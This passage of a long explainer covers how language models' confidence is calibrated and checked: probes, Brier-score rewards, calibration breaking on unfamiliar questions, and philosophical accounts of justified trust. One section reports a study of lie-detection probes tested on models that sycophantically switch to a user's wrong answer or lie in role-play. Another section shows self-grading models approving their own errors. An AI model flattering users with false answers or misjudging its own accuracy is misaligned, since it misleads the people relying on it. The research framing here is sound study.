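In one case, Qwen named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the researchers changed 85 to 66 in the reasoning and the final line but left the wrong answer in place. Another language model then rejected examples whose wording didn't match the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. The researchers trained the base version of each model on 10,000 of the examples that passed.

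The table shows how Qwen's stated confidence changed, along with the results of training on other targets.

| Target for stated confidence | ECE on TriviaQA | AUROC on TriviaQA | Average ECE on three other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 |
| The model's original stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 |
| Share of sampled answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 |
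| Probe's score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 |

Training on the original numbers hardly helped, so the improvement came from the new targets. The last row fits the earlier finding that the probe is better at judging questions than at judging different answers to the same question.

The measured share of right answers was a worse target than the probe's score. This is more surprising, because the measured share was the more accurate estimate of the model's accuracy on the training questions. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score is easier to learn. It depends only on the hidden state, so the model can learn to compute it for a new question. The measured share also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorise that variation.

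One experiment tested this by mixing the two targets. Targets that kept the probe's ranking of the examples but used the measured accuracies as values gave an average ECE of 0.145 on the three other sets. Targets that kept the ranking by measured accuracy but used the probe's values gave 0.233, no better than measured accuracy alone. Most of the benefit on new sets of questions therefore came from the probe's ranking.

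Distillation also passes on the probe's failure to detect some errors. Like the probe, the trained model stayed confident when it gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning can train stated confidence without a probe. A common method rewards a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives it no reason to report doubt. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond binary rewards*, have the model state a confidence p with each answer and subtract a Brier-score penalty:

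reward = C − (p − C)²

Here C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when p equals q and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true chance. If q is 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7, 0.45 for stating 0.9, and 0.40 for stating 1.

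The best possible reward is q², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model still gains by giving its best answer. With the penalty alone, it could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and C, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would have an average penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when the model states 100% confidence.

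The reward can't supply information that the representation lacks. Describing the reward to the model doesn't guarantee calibration either. The prompt in the forecasting study describes the same reward, with one point subtracted, and the model's stated confidence was still too high.

Training with calibration rewards can still produce large gains. Sarfati and colleagues reproduced a later method by Ma and colleagues, which trains the reasoning and the stated confidence separately because rewards for accuracy and calibration can conflict. On competition mathematics, the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's token probabilities rose from 0.752 to 0.865 with this training. The lowest ECE from any source other than a probe fell from 0.270 to 0.125, but this comparison is less direct because the first figure comes from adjusted token probabilities and the second from adjusted stated confidence.

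The Brier score also works as an ordinary training loss, without reinforcement learning. Xi and colleagues tested ConfTuner, which uses it this way, on Qwen3-14B. ConfTuner cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.048 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.125 on the three other sets. On those three sets, it ranked answers better than the distilled model, with an average AUROC of 0.815 against 0.783, but its calibration was slightly worse.

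ConfTuner trains only the final confidence number, which can then contradict the rest of the response. About 22% of responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning. In 28% of those, ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for the distilled model.

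## Does calibration hold on questions unlike those it was fitted on?

Calibration often fails on unfamiliar questions, even when no single question has become harder. The ranking of answers by confidence holds more often, though not always. In a study of video models, a readout that was off by 10 to 14 percentage points on familiar benchmarks was off by 81 points on an outside one, but still ranked the cases fairly well. Calibration has carried over in some tests, mostly between similar kinds of questions.

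### How a new mix of questions breaks calibration

Suppose a model encodes many different questions x as the same internal representation z. Its accuracy on answers with that representation is an average over those questions:

P(C = 1 | z) = Σₓ P(C = 1 | x) × P(x | z)

Here C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P(x | z) is the share of question x among all the questions that the model encodes as z. If people start asking different questions, these shares change and so does the average, even though the model is as likely as before to answer each question correctly.

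In the earlier example, a model answers 1,000 questions, 800 by correct recall and 200 by false association, and both kinds of recall leave it in the same state. A calibrated readout of that state gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Suppose users then ask more about people like Obama, whose names carry strong false associations, and the next 1,000 questions produce 400 correct recalls and 600 false associations. The readout still gives every answer 0.8 because its input hasn't changed, but only 40% of the answers are right.

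| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| New mix | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| New mix, after refitting | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |

Monitoring the activations could not detect this change, because they look the same as before. Fifty labelled answers would be enough to detect it, since the measured accuracy would be about 40%, with a standard error of 7 points, instead of the expected 80%. Refitting then restores calibration, but every answer still gets the same confidence.

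This failure can't happen if all questions the model encodes as z have the same chance of a right answer, because the average of equal numbers is the same however they are weighted. A representation from which the question can be fully recovered meets this condition, since each z then encodes only one question. Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that the relation between inputs and outcomes can stay fixed while that between representations and outcomes changes, and that in general only such an invertible representation rules this out.

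Calibration also survives if the share of correct answers within each representation stays the same. With 400 correct recalls and 100 false associations, a confidence of 0.8 would still be right. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) likewise leaves open that a representation that has lost relevant information may be unharmed by some changes in the mix of questions, though not by all.

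A real hidden state contains thousands of numbers and may be close to invertible, but this is of limited help because a readout reduces the hidden state to a single confidence value p, and the formula also holds with p in place of z. Many questions share the same p but have different chances of being answered correctly. For example, the earlier model gave every answer a confidence of 0.8 and was right on 95% of medical questions and 65% of legal ones, so it was calibrated on an even mix. If its customers ask only legal questions, its accuracy falls to 65% while its confidence stays at 0.8.

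Developers can try to correct for a new mix of questions by giving more weight to old, labelled questions whose representations have become more common. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) constructs a case where this has no effect. Each input has several features, and the outcome depends only on the first. The new data contain more inputs with a high first feature, but the representation records only the second, whose distribution hasn't changed, so every weight is 1. The readout's average stays at 0.5, while the true rate can rise to nearly 0.75.

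### What models learn when they are trained to predict their own accuracy

A readout may also fail because of what it learned from its training questions. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and answered without writing out any reasoning. As with P(IK), the training adjusted both the model and a probe.

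Because the questions had fixed options, the researchers could read a model's answer probabilities directly. They took the probability of the right option as the model's accuracy on a question. They measured output consistency as

consistency = 1 − H ÷ ln M

where H is the entropy of the answer probabilities and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability.

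The test questions came from topics absent from training. The medical models, for example, trained on 18 fields such as surgery and pharmacology and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the gain may come from switching from stated confidence to a probe, since there was no trained version of stated confidence or untrained version of the probe to compare.

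Yax and colleagues then examined what the trained confidence was tracking. These are the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test questions | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

In medicine, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy, though the training target was accuracy. In arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy more closely. The arithmetic test was much closer to the training questions, since it consisted of easy multiplication and the model had trained on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication.

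The difference matters most when a model is consistently wrong. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A confidence that depends only on consistency must be the same in both cases. On the medical questions, Qwen's confidence was far too high on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess.

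Consistency is still a reasonable guide, because a model that is good at a subject usually chooses the right option consistently. But confidence based on consistency stays calibrated only while the share of consistent answers that are right stays the same. If false associations become more common, the confidence fails in the same way as the readout in the 400/600 example.

Further tests suggest that distance from the training questions determines whether a model's confidence mainly tracks accuracy or consistency. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, it tracked consistency on every subject, including arithmetic, so the subject of the test questions alone can't explain the pattern. Across individual questions, confidence leaned more towards consistency the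 further a question was from the 100 most similar training questions (a correlation of 0.49).

The models also learned the two signals at different times, tracking consistency early in training. After several passes through the science or medical questions, their confidence matched their accuracy on those questions almost perfectly, but on new topics it still followed consistency. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to that of an outside observer who has seen a model's results and knows which topics it is good at. That knowledge is little help in judging the model on a topic the observer has never seen tested.

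A probe on the last layer can pick up the answer probabilities that the model is about to produce, so Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with probes in the middle of the network. On medical questions, confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy (0.88 against 0.76), so the effect doesn't depend on reading the output. But confidence tracked accuracy in arithmetic much less closely than before, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. The distance-based account therefore holds for probes at the end of the network, but may not hold for others.

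The study covers small models and short factual questions, and it measures correlation rather than calibration. But it gives a reason to distrust good results on familiar topics. A developer who tests a readout on questions close to its training data may find that it tracks accuracy, then deploy it on topics where it tracks only consistency.

### Truth probes on new kinds of falsehood

A probe can also fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. They used five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

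They also built two more unusual tests. In the first, the model answered a science question, and then a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer asked it again. Switching to the user's answer counted as sycophantic lying. In the second, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and true ones counted as lies. On both tests, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of only about 0.55.

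In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the dishonest-person data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, which means it mostly ranked false statements above true ones. Reversing its output would give 0.72. The labels in the dishonest-person data partly explain this, since they mark true statements as lies. But if they were the whole explanation, probes trained on ordinary truths should have scored well below 0.5 on the dishonest-person data, and they scored slightly above 0.5.

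When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of data together, it did well on every one. The activations therefore contained a general signal that probes trained on one kind had missed. The researchers removed directions from the activations step by step and found some that worked for every kind of truth and others that worked for only one. Both types of direction fit training data of a single kind, so that data can't show which type a probe has picked up.

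They could also account for almost all the variation in how well probes transferred. For two probes with weights a and b, and test activations with covariance Σ, they computed

similarity = aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Across pairs of datasets, this similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it makes sense that a probe does well on a new dataset when its scores agree with those of a probe trained there. Computing the similarity also requires training that second probe on labels from the new dataset, which limits its use as a warning.

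Chat training made transfer harder. In the base versions of the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.59.

Detectors for a model's own mistakes have similar difficulties. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that none of the detectors they tested did better than chance on data from a new source. They suggest that detectors for a narrower kind of error might do better.

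### Removing shortcuts from the labels

One reason for poor transfer is that a probe can learn a shortcut. If a model's wrong answers on one dataset tend to be longer than its right ones, a probe can score well by detecting length, and then fail where length means something else. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to block such shortcuts by changing the labels. After each answer they added the word "True" or "False", and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate:

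| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 1 |
| Right | False | 0 |
| Wrong | True | 0 |
| Wrong | False | 1 |

With equal numbers of all four, the length or style of an answer no longer predicts the label by itself, and neither does the added word. The researchers trained small neural networks as probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA, the second of which covers many obscure subjects. The table compares their AUROC with that of probes trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

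| Model | HaluEval, ordinary labels | HaluEval, balanced labels | PopQA, ordinary labels | PopQA, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.585 | 0.573 |

Probes trained on the balanced labels transferred better in five of the six tests. On TriviaQA itself, probes trained on the ordinary labels did better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if they had relied on cues specific to TriviaQA. For Qwen, the ordinary probe was much worse even on TriviaQA, so its weaker result on HaluEval may have little to do with shortcuts.

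The labels may not fully explain the difference between the two sets of probes. The probes also read the activations at different tokens, one set at the added word and the other at the end of the answer. Their tasks differed too, since judging whether a word fits an answer isn't quite the same as judging the answer. And a neural network can still exploit length by combining it with the added word, for example by learning that "True" after a long answer is usually inappropriate. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility and the difference in tokens. They measured only ranking, and the best transfer score, 0.745, is well below what a user would need to catch most mistakes with little effort.

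### A ranking that survived and a calibration that didn't

In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) applied a probe to new data and measured both its ranking and its calibration. The probe uses the activations of a model that answers questions about video to predict whether the video shown so far contains the evidence needed to answer, not whether the model's answer is right. If the question is about the colour of an object that hasn't yet appeared, the score should be low, however confident the model is. The probe has the same form as one that estimates correctness and can lose its calibration in the same way.

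The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.104, 0.144 and 0.139 on three familiar benchmarks. The researchers then took a probe fitted on 3,059 video clips, 69% of which contained the evidence, and applied it unchanged to 3,913 clips from OVO-Bench, an outside benchmark where only 13% of clips contained it.

| Result on OVO-Bench | Value |
|---|---|
| AUROC of the transferred probe | 0.748 |
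| AUROC of a probe fitted on OVO-Bench | 0.832 |
| ECE of the transferred probe | 0.808 |
| Average score | 0.94 |
| Share of clips with the evidence | 0.13 |
| Share of clips with a score above 0.5 | 0.993 |

The ECE nearly equals the average score minus the share of clips that contained the evidence, so the probe was overconfident at nearly every score level. With a cutoff of 0.5, its yes-or-no judgments were right only 13.8% of the time.

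The drop from 69% to 13% can't be the only cause. If the probe had scored clips with the evidence and clips without it as before, the average score should have fallen, because fewer clips had the evidence. The activations on the new footage were probably also shifted in a direction that raises the score. A shift like this can ruin calibration without changing the ranking. For example, if two clips have raw scores of −1 and 1, the probe outputs 0.27 and 0.73. Adding 3 to both raw scores changes the outputs to 0.88 and 0.98, but the second clip still ranks higher.

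The ranking of answers by confidence doesn't always hold on unfamiliar kinds of questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measured confidence on biomedical questions using token probabilities, output consistency and stated confidence. On questions that were extremely difficult for the model, the ranking was close to random, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

### Why the repair needed labels

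Ben-Ami and colleagues repaired the video probe with labels from eight OVO-Bench videos. They changed only the constant it adds to the raw score before converting the result to a number between 0 and 1. Across 200 random choices of eight videos, this raised the average accuracy of its yes-or-no judgments from 13.8% to 86.5%.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "no" would be right on the 86.9% of clips that lack the evidence. The repair stopped the probe from marking the evidence as present in nearly every clip, but it didn't make the probe's yes-or-no judgments useful. The ranking is still useful, because it can be used to pick the most promising moment in a video without any cutoff.

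The same repair generally helped when the share of clips with the evidence differed from the share in the balanced data used to standardise the probe. In seven such tests, eight labelled videos closed 93% of the gap between the transferred probe's accuracy and the best that any cutoff could achieve. In five tests where the share hadn't changed, the new labels made accuracy slightly worse, because eight videos give only a noisy estimate and there was little to fix. Developers can't tell which case applies unless they know the share in the new data, and they may not.

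The researchers also explain why two common corrections would fail here without labels. One estimates the new share of clips with the evidence from how often the probe outputs "yes". Suppose that, on the old data, a probe outputs "yes" for 80% of clips with the evidence and 30% of clips without it. If only the share changes, the probe should output "yes" for between 30% and 80% of new clips. A rate of 99.3% is outside that range, so the method's closest estimate is that every clip has the evidence, when only 13% do.

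The other correction, temperature scaling, can't move a score across 0.5. At the highest temperatures it brings every score close to 0.5, which would still be about 37 points too high on OVO-Bench. These arguments cover only two methods. Other methods that don't use labels can work when their assumptions hold, but unlabelled data isn't enough to check those assumptions, as Garg and colleagues proved for accuracy.

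### When calibration carried over

The probe that Xi and colleagues fitted on trivia questions stayed well calibrated on other factual questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the confidence that a model expresses in words, and tests the adjustment on exam questions, questions about a passage and questions about common misconceptions. For one way of measuring that confidence, the method reduced a generalised form of ECE by an average of 0.12 when fitted and tested on the same dataset, and by an average of 0.08 when fitted on one dataset and tested on another. Calibration improved in all six of these cross-dataset combinations.

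*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA. Its method had an average ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.085 for standard training on preferences between answers. The change in questions was mild, since both datasets ask short factual ones.

Moving from mathematics to factual questions is a bigger step. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model on mathematics to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. On trivia and difficult science questions, this method had a lower ECE than the best single-confidence method, for models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. The paper treats SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, as a more extreme change to be judged separately, and acknowledges that calibration on unfamiliar questions remains difficult.

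*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate companion to estimate a model's confidence, and reports that a companion trained on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions. The companion worked less well when the researchers attached it to a model trained to reason about its own confidence. They think this model's training had shifted its internal representations further from those the companion was trained on.

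Several of these results show only that one method does better than another on new questions, not that its confidence is accurate enough to act on. The ranking of methods can also change between familiar and new questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted its method on some languages and tested it on others. Its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, though the method's formal guarantee doesn't hold when the language changes. But a variant based on token probabilities, which was well calibrated on familiar data, did worse than unadjusted token probabilities when it was fitted on one mathematics dataset and tested on another. A developer who compared the two versions only on familiar questions could easily have chosen the one that does worse on new ones.

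## What justifies relying on a model's confidence in itself?

Relying on a model's confidence is justified when someone has checked, against a source other than the model, how often answers given with that confidence are right. The model's own judgment of its reliability isn't enough. People come to trust instruments they don't understand in much the same way, and philosophers have long argued about what makes such trust reasonable.

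The circularity objection to relying on a model's confidence has four steps:

1. A model's answer and its confidence in that answer come from the same internal representation.
2. That representation is sometimes wrong, and the user doesn't know whether it is wrong this time.
3. A source whose reliability is in doubt can't provide evidence of its own reliability.
4. So the model's confidence gives the user no reason to trust the answer.

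The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid had a similar worry about human reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest, since a liar would also say yes.

The man's word is useless because honest men and liars give the same answer. But if someone had asked 100 men known to be honest and 100 known liars the same question, and 10 of the honest men and 60 of the liars had hesitated, then hesitation would be evidence of lying, even though it comes from the man himself. Step 3 is right about the man's word, but it doesn't apply to his hesitation, because someone else has measured how often honest men and liars hesitate. A model's confidence can be evidence in the same way.

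### Trusting a process without understanding it

The standard philosophical defence of this kind of trust is reliabilism. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argues that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Sight and memory usually qualify, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. Goldman's example is someone who has forgotten the compelling evidence they once had for a belief. They can't defend the belief, but Goldman still counts it as justified. The process doesn't have to be perfect either, so a justified belief can be false.

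David Armstrong, another early reliabilist, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Suppose a nurse checks a thermometer against a certified one at 20 temperatures between 35 and 42 °C, and the two never differ by more than 0.1 °C. When the thermometer later shows a patient's temperature as 38.6 °C, the nurse can justifiably believe that the patient has a fever, without knowing how the sensor works or taking a second measurement.

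The nurse's comparison doesn't justify trusting the thermometer in a freezer, or in five years if the sensor ages. The choice of test cases also matters, because a thermometer stuck at 37 °C would pass if the nurse tried it only on healthy people, just as a model that always reports the same confidence can pass a calibration test.

Goldman's theory needs some adjustment to apply to a language model, because Goldman, "with some hesitation", counts only processes inside the believer's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes an extension by Sanford Goldberg, in which the justification for accepting an informant's claim depends partly on how reliable the informant's own processes are. If the informant is a model, the relevant process would run from the question, through the model's activations, to the user's decision to accept the answer.

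A harder problem is that the process includes a faulty representation. Goldman points out that good reasoning leads to true conclusions only if its premises are true, so he requires the premises to be justified too. The California features that Anthropic's researchers put into Claude acted as a false premise. One might conclude that a readout of a faulty representation can't justify anything.

That would follow if the readout used the content of the representation as a premise, for example by taking the model's stored claim that Obama was born in Chicago as evidence that he was. But a readout fitted to correctness labels uses the pattern of the activations. That pattern is present whether or not it encodes a falsehood, and the labels show how often answers with similar patterns were right.

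Goldman's reply is weakest when the user has no evidence that the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the president is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, but BonJour thinks it clearly isn't. A customer who accepts every answer to which a model assigns 90% confidence, without knowing whether anyone has tested those confidence levels, is in Norman's position even if they happen to be well calibrated.

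Reliabilists have several responses to Norman's case, but BonJour has a point in practice. If one of two systems has reliable confidence, that doesn't help a company choose between them unless the company knows which one it is.

### A gauge checked against its own readings

Gathering evidence of reliability can itself be circular. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) considers an obvious way to show that sight is reliable, which is to check many beliefs based on sight, find that 97% are true, and conclude that sight can be trusted. But to check whether there is a goldfinch outside the window, someone has to look at the bird or a photograph of it. Alston calls this argument epistemically circular because nobody can accept its premises without already trusting their eyes. It isn't circular in the usual logical sense, since the conclusion isn't one of the premises.

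Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If seeing a goldfinch justifies the belief that it is there, without earlier proof that sight is reliable, then the premises are justified and can support the conclusion. But the argument can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts their eyes. In later work quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston admits that this is "a stone instead of bread". It doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust, because a believer in crystal balls could also argue that, if crystal balls are reliable, their record can show it.

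Jonathan Vogel (2000) turned the problem into an objection to reliabilism. In his example, Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, though it is. She sees that it reads "full", believes that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever checking the tank. Every step uses a reliable process, so simple reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified. Vogel calls this bootstrapping and considers it absurd.

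Stewart Cohen (2002) showed that bootstrapping is a problem for any theory, not just reliabilism, that lets a source justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable. Requiring that reason in advance also creates a problem, because the reason must itself come from some source, and we would then need a reason to think that source reliable. James Van Cleve argues that this leads to scepticism about almost everything.

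Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, offers a diagnosis that avoids having to choose between the two. Roxanne's procedure is what Titelbaum calls a no-lose investigation. For a claim p, such as "the gauge is reliable", an investigation is no-lose if:

- p isn't justified for the investigator at the start;
- the investigator knows that the investigation won't justify believing that p is false;
- the investigator knows that, if p is true, the investigation will justify believing it.

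Roxanne will conclude that the gauge matches the tank whatever it reads, so she cannot discover a fault in it. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification would allow this. He compares Roxanne to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell stories of his conquests, making up convincing ones if he has none. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are all true, because he would have heard convincing stories either way.

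If Roxanne put a dipstick in the tank, she might find it half empty when the gauge reads "full". A developer can similarly check a model's confidence against outside labels, for example by comparing 500 answers given 0.9 confidence with reliable records. About 450 should be right, but the developer might find that only 300 are. Because the test could have shown that the confidence was badly wrong, a good result is evidence in its favour.

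A model that grades itself is much closer to Roxanne. Suppose it answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. When it marks its answers, it approves all 800 right ones and also 170 of the 200 wrong ones, because the false associations that produced those errors are still there. It therefore calculates its accuracy as 97%, when the true figure is 80%.

Self-grading can produce evidence against a model, so it isn't strictly a no-lose investigation. The model did reject 30 of its answers, and rejecting half would have been good evidence of a problem. But a model that approves all its answers may only be repeating its mistakes. Using a different model as the grader helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes, which is uncertain when they were trained on much the same text.

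A language model's recall can be checked independently, since anyone can look up where Obama was born. It therefore isn't what Alston calls a "basic" source, meaning one that every good argument for its reliability has to rely on. Human sight may be basic. A sceptic could still doubt the outside labels because they depend on human perception, memory and testimony, which nobody can check without using them. But that doubt applies equally to dipsticks and certified thermometers, so it gives no special reason to distrust a model.

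### Computational reliabilism and a critic

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply reliabilism to computer simulations, which carry out too many steps for anyone to follow. Under their "computational reliabilism", people can be justified in trusting a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. They describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: verifying and validating the program, testing whether its results are robust, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

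Validation against outside labels directly tests whether a model's confidence is reliable, and a history of use is just as good if someone has recorded which answers were right. Robustness is weaker evidence, since a model with a strong false association may give the same wrong answer however the user words the question. Experts can suggest where such associations are likely, but someone still has to test the suggestions.

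Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, object to reliabilism about machine learning in general. They argue that reliability can't supply the moral justification that some high-stakes uses also need, and that this justification requires human processes around the system's outputs.

Their objection applies to computational reliabilism too. If a clinic accepts every diagnosis with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95%, one in 20 of those patients gets a wrong diagnosis. The model's track record justifies expecting that error rate, but it doesn't settle whether the clinic may expose patients to that risk, or who is responsible for the mistakes. A reliabilist can accept this point, because Goldman's theory is about when a belief is justified, while relying on a diagnosis is an action that affects other people.

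### What justifies a confidence of 70%?

Goldman's theory counts true and false beliefs, but a confidence of 0.7 is neither true nor false. Tang starts from this problem in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* ("credence" is the philosophers' word for a degree of confidence). Pettigrew (2018) compares Tang's proposed solution with one based on the work of Jeff Dunn in *What is justified credence?*

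For Dunn, a process that produces credences is reliable if it is well calibrated, not only in actual cases but also in ones that could easily have happened. Tang looks instead at the ground of a credence, meaning the information it is actually based on. A credence x in a claim X is justified if it is close to the objective probability of X given that ground g:

P(X | g) ≈ x

Pettigrew shows that the two accounts agree if Dunn's process is defined narrowly, as the process that gives credence x to X on ground g. Both accounts also fit the readout E[C | Z], which sets the confidence in each answer to the accuracy of all answers with the same representation. If X is the claim that an answer is right and g is the model's representation, this readout gives exactly the credence the formula requires, however distorted the representation is.

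But neither account explains why such a match is worth having. Calibration can't be the whole reason, because even a constant forecast can be calibrated. Pettigrew starts from accuracy and counts a credence as justified if no other credence has a noticeably higher expected accuracy given the ground. Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, that credence is the objective probability, which gives the same formula.

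The ground for a credence may leave out something the person knows. In one of Pettigrew's examples, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, half of them white. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but considers only its number and gives a credence of 0.5 that it is white. This credence fits the ground the person used but ignores the color they saw. A user makes the same mistake if they adopt a model's 0.9 confidence despite knowing that the model often gets this kind of question wrong.

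### One answer, many success rates

For Tang, the objective probability is roughly how often claims like X are true when there are grounds like g. The difficulty is deciding which claims and grounds are similar enough to count. The claim that Obama was born in Chicago is always false, so taken alone it is true 0% of the time. To get a figure between 0 and 1, someone has to group it with other claims, and it belongs to many groups with different success rates. This is called the reference class problem.

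Reliabilists face a version of it called the generality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who sees a maple tree on a sunny afternoon and believes there is one near his house. The process behind this belief could be classified as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each may have a different reliability.

The invented figures below show the same problem for a single answer, where a model names a celebrity's birthplace with a confidence of 0.9.

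| Group of answers given 0.9 | Labelled answers | Share right | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2,000 | 90% | 0.7 points |
| About people | 400 | 84% | 1.8 points |
| About celebrities' birthplaces | 50 | 70% | 6.5 points |
| The same, where the celebrity has strong links to another city | 5 | 40% | 22 points |

The figure for all answers is precise but doesn't reflect the question's topic. The figure for the smallest group does, but it is based on only five answers, far too few to rely on.

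James Beebe proposes solving the generality problem by using the broadest group that can't be divided further in any way that affects reliability. Critics argue that this can reduce reliability to truth. When the facts don't change, a detailed enough description will always separate right answers from wrong ones, leaving groups with success rates of 100% and 0%. Jack Lyons proposes using the procedure that produced the belief, together with the conditions that affect how well it works, such as the lighting when someone looks at a tree. For a language model, these conditions might include the model's version, the prompt, and whether it could search the web.

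Without settling this debate, a user can sensibly choose the narrowest group that they can recognise before knowing the right answer and that has enough labelled answers for a reasonably precise estimate. In the table, that is probably celebrities' birthplaces, so the user should put the chance that the answer is right nearer 70% than 90%. Someone who doesn't know that the person is a celebrity could reasonably use 84% for the same answer. A published confidence is therefore much more useful if the developer names the group of questions it was measured on.

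### Reporting the model's own uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose a different goal, which they call faithful uncertainty, where the confidence a model expresses matches how likely it is to give the same answer again, whether or not that answer is true. For example, "I'm not sure" would mean that the model might well give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model could in principle learn to do this without being able to distinguish truth from error, because everything it has to report is inside the model.

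The circularity objection doesn't apply to faithful uncertainty. If the confidence is a claim about the model, then the model's own behaviour is the right evidence for it. A developer can compare the confidence a model expresses with how consistent its outputs are, without knowing the right answer.

The user gains answers that a stricter system would withhold. If a model has a well-calibrated confidence of 60% in each of 100 answers, a system that must avoid mistakes would have to withhold them all, losing about 60 right answers to prevent about 40 wrong ones. A faithful system would give all 100 and mark them as uncertain, so the user could treat them as hypotheses to check. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a possibility that needs testing. They also expect faithful uncertainty to help agents decide when to search for information and how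 far to trust a source that conflicts with what the model recalls.

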